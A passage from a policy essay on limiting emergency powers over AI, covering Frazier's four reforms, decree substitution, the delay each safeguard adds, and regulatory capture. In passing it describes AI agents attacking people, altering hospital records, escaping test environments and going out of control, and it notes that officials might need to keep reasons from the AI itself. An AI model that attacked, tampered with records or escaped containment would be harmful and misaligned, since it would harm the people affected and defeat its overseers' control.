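A statute could list the capabilities that an emergency order may restrict, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to make weapons or copying a model to new servers. It could also forbid any order that depends on the opinions in a model's output. The boundary wouldn't always be clear, because blocking instructions for making a nerve agent also restricts what people can read, but a court could distinguish those instructions from a call to protest.

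### The Cato Institute's proposal

In an October 2026 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Kevin Frazier made the fullest argument for limiting AI emergency powers. He accepts that AI might one day justify a governor's use of emergency powers, but he worries that officials will claim them before there is an emergency. In a poll he cites, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought it moderately or significantly likely.

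Many states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. These laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. Frazier wants legislatures to narrow them for AI before a crisis. He announces four reforms but numbers three, the last of which combines a limit on duration with a limit on scope:

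- **An objective trigger.** A governor would need verifiable findings. Public anxiety wouldn't be enough, and neither would a developer's internal warning that nobody independent had examined. The findings could come from a technical body with no ties to the company involved, and could concern a specific kind of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid.
- **Legislative approval.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
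- **Limited duration.** Every declaration would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **Limited scope.** The law would say which tools officials may use in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property or suspending unrelated statutes.

The June order illustrates how the second reform could work, although a federal department issued it and Frazier writes mainly about governors. Under a 14-day rule, the order would have lapsed on 26 June unless Congress had approved it. Officials began to relax it that day anyway, so the rule might have changed little. The rule would have mattered more if the two sides had still been deadlocked.

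The limit on scope is probably the most valuable of the four, because Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when doing so gave them more power. The trigger is harder to design. In July 2026, the first evidence that OpenAI's agents were attacking anyone came from the companies' own records, which nobody independent had examined. Frazier's rule would have made a governor wait for an independent examination before acting.

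The demand for an objective trigger became more topical on 2 December when, as The New Republic reported, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in the Senate. He was asking Congress to act and did not invoke any legal power. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* objected that using the phrase now could make people less willing to believe a real warning later.

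### What officials do without a statute

People who favour a standing power reply that governments without one will improvise. An opinion piece in The Progressive argues for a legal authority, set up in advance, to shut down a dangerous system at the start of a crisis. Leicht predicts in *Locked Down* that politicians will abandon their attachment to liberty once the danger becomes visible enough. If both are right, refusing to pass a narrow law will lead officials to use a broader one, with fewer rules about evidence and appeals.

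The pandemic offers some support for this. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. Among democracies whose constitutions gave the government few extra powers in an emergency, 79 per cent of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41 per cent of those with strong decree powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt infer that governments treat decrees and emergency declarations as substitutes. In earlier research, they also found that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declare emergencies more often.

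Even where a constitution grants only narrow emergency powers, an unwritten doctrine may let the government exceed them. Denmark's constitution has one section on emergencies, which lets the government pass provisional laws when parliament can't meet. But *Covid-19 and Emergency laws in Denmark* explains that Danish lawyers also recognise a doctrine of "constitutional necessity", under which the government can take otherwise unconstitutional measures without declaring an emergency.

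The Michigan case only partly supports the argument. Whitmer had a statute, and when she could no longer use it, her officials turned to others. President Trump also turned to other statutes when the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law did not authorise his tariffs. A new AI statute could likewise just add to existing powers, unless Congress made it the only legal basis for a halt order.

Judges could also help hold officials to the new law. An essay on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment proposes that courts presume a broad emergency law grants no new power where a more specific law would ordinarily cover the action. The presumption would have done little for Anthropic in June 2026, because no specific law on halting AI models existed. If Congress passed one, a company could argue that officials had to follow it instead of relying on a broad emergency law. Even people who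 mainly fear misuse therefore have a reason to want such a law, provided it is narrow.

### How much time does each limit cost?

A limit slows the first hours of a response only if officials must meet it before acting. The delays below are rough guesses that assume the regulator has prepared.

| Limit | When officials must satisfy it | Delay to the first measure | Misuse it makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
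| Objective trigger | Before the order | Hours, or almost none for a provisional order | Acting on public fear or a grudge |
| Two independent officials | Before the order | Minutes to 2 hours | Targeting an opponent, favouring a competitor |
| Least restrictive measure | Before the order | Minutes, with a prepared list | Punishing a company with a needless shutdown |
| Published reasons | Within a day | None | Hidden motives, restrictions on speech |
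| Rapid court review | Within days | None | Orders without a legal basis |
| Sunset clause | On a fixed date | None | Keeping the power after the emergency |
| Compensation | Months later | None directly, though officials may hesitate | Careless or vindictive orders |
| Review after every use | Months later | None | Repeating the same abuse |

An objective trigger adds the most delay because somebody has to produce the finding. In the earlier example of the hospital group, testers took six hours from the call to confirm that the AI agent was altering records when the developer supplied its logs promptly, and sixteen hours when it didn't. At 100 unwanted changes an hour, waiting for the finding would mean 600 altered records in the first case and 1,600 in the second.

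Lawmakers could avoid most of that delay by letting officials impose the one-day block on changing records as a provisional order after one credible report. The block would end unless testers confirmed the fault, so a false alarm would cost $2 million. The law would also have to forbid a second provisional order on the same evidence, or officials could renew the block every day on a weak suspicion.

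Requiring two officials to agree costs less time but creates another problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each official judging alone approves one unjustified order in ten and refuses one justified order in ten. If both must sign, the chance that an unjustified order gets through falls to

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

but the chance that they block a justified one rises to

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent

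That second figure is alarming in a real emergency. If a third official decides whenever the first two disagree, both kinds of error fall to 2.8 per cent, and the third is needed in only 18 per cent of cases.

The calculation assumes that the officials make mistakes independently. Two cabinet members who serve the same president may share a grudge, and then the second signature would mostly add delay. The heads of the regulator and the safety institute would be a better pair, with a retired judge on call to break ties, as long as no minister could dismiss any of the three over the decision.

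Officials can quickly choose the least restrictive measure if they have already listed the options and what each would interrupt. Without a list, they could spend the first evening of a crisis arguing about whether a milder restriction would work. The law should require only that they choose the mildest measure they reasonably expect to work, because nobody can prove beforehand that a measure will succeed.

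Officials can publish their reasons for an emergency order within a day without slowing the response in the first hours. Publishing them before the order takes effect could warn an attacker or the AI system itself. Some details, such as an unrepaired flaw, would have to stay secret for longer, but officials could show them to a court.

Court review is of limited use if it is slow. Michigan's supreme court ruled almost seven months after the COVID-19 emergency began, when the governor had already issued nearly all her orders. A judge could hold a first hearing on an emergency order about an AI model within three days, while the order stayed in force. Judges would need technical help, since they might otherwise lift an order that was working, as some courts did with COVID-19 rules.

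Sunset clauses are easy to adopt but can cause problems when the expiry date arrives. Denmark's more important COVID-19 powers were due to expire on 1 March 2021 unless parliament repealed them sooner. A fixed date works well if the legislature is sitting. Otherwise, a necessary order could lapse while an AI agent is still out of control, so the law should let legislators meet remotely, as several parliaments did in 2020. Legislators could also renew every order without reviewing it. Requiring new evidence at each renewal, as Frazier calls for, would help prevent this.

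Bjørnskov and Voigt would go further and, when an emergency ends, cancel any legislation passed during it. For AI, this would prevent a temporary rule on who may use a model from becoming permanent by default.

Compensation needs the most careful design. The Pennsylvania brewer who had built a patio bore a loss he couldn't have foreseen, and a developer or hospital could lose far more. On the figures used earlier, a worldwide shutdown costs $50 million a day, so a mistaken two-week order would cost $700 million. The treasury should pay this rather than the regulator. If the money came from the regulator's own budget, the regulator would almost never order a shutdown, because it would pay for every false alarm while the benefits of correct orders went to patients.

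It would also be wrong to pay full compensation for every false alarm, because a developer whose agent had repeatedly escaped its test environment would then have less reason to control it. Compensation could depend on whether officials had reasonable grounds at the time and whether the developer had caused the suspicion, for example by refusing to hand over logs. Compensation would not deter a government willing to spend public money to hurt an opponent, so it can only supplement the other limits.

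### When the regulator won't act

Almost all these limits restrain officials who want to use the power too much, but do nothing about officials who are too close to the industry to use it at all. During the pandemic, the legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele used the term "executive underreach" for the failure of leaders such as Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro to protect their populations. Capture by industry is one possible cause, because a regulator that relies on developers for access, expertise and future jobs may come to see problems as they do.

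California gives some grounds for concern. *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, describes the state as largely aligned with the companies it regulates. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both laws on outside evaluators that Governor Newsom signed in September, and developers were already working towards the kind of shutdown mechanism he wants. Two years earlier, he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, which several of the largest developers fiercely opposed, according to a CalMatters story republished by KPBS.

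That record doesn't prove capture. Newsom changed his mind after a series of attacks by AI agents alarmed the public, and a company can support a law because it is a good one. Developers also sometimes disagree. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI supported a narrower version.

Some of the Californian recommendations would make capture harder. Under them, CalMatters reported, the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that was no longer independent and would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. A former employee may be the only person willing to say that the regulator knew about a problem and ignored it.

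Reviews should therefore cover serious alarms after which officials did nothing, as well as every use of the power. The duty officer would record the evidence for each alarm, the decision and any contact with the developer. Reviewers from outside the regulator would read these records every year and publish how often officials had declined to act for each company. One developer might receive few orders because its models were safer, and reviewers could check this by comparing the evidence in its files with the evidence that had led to orders against others.
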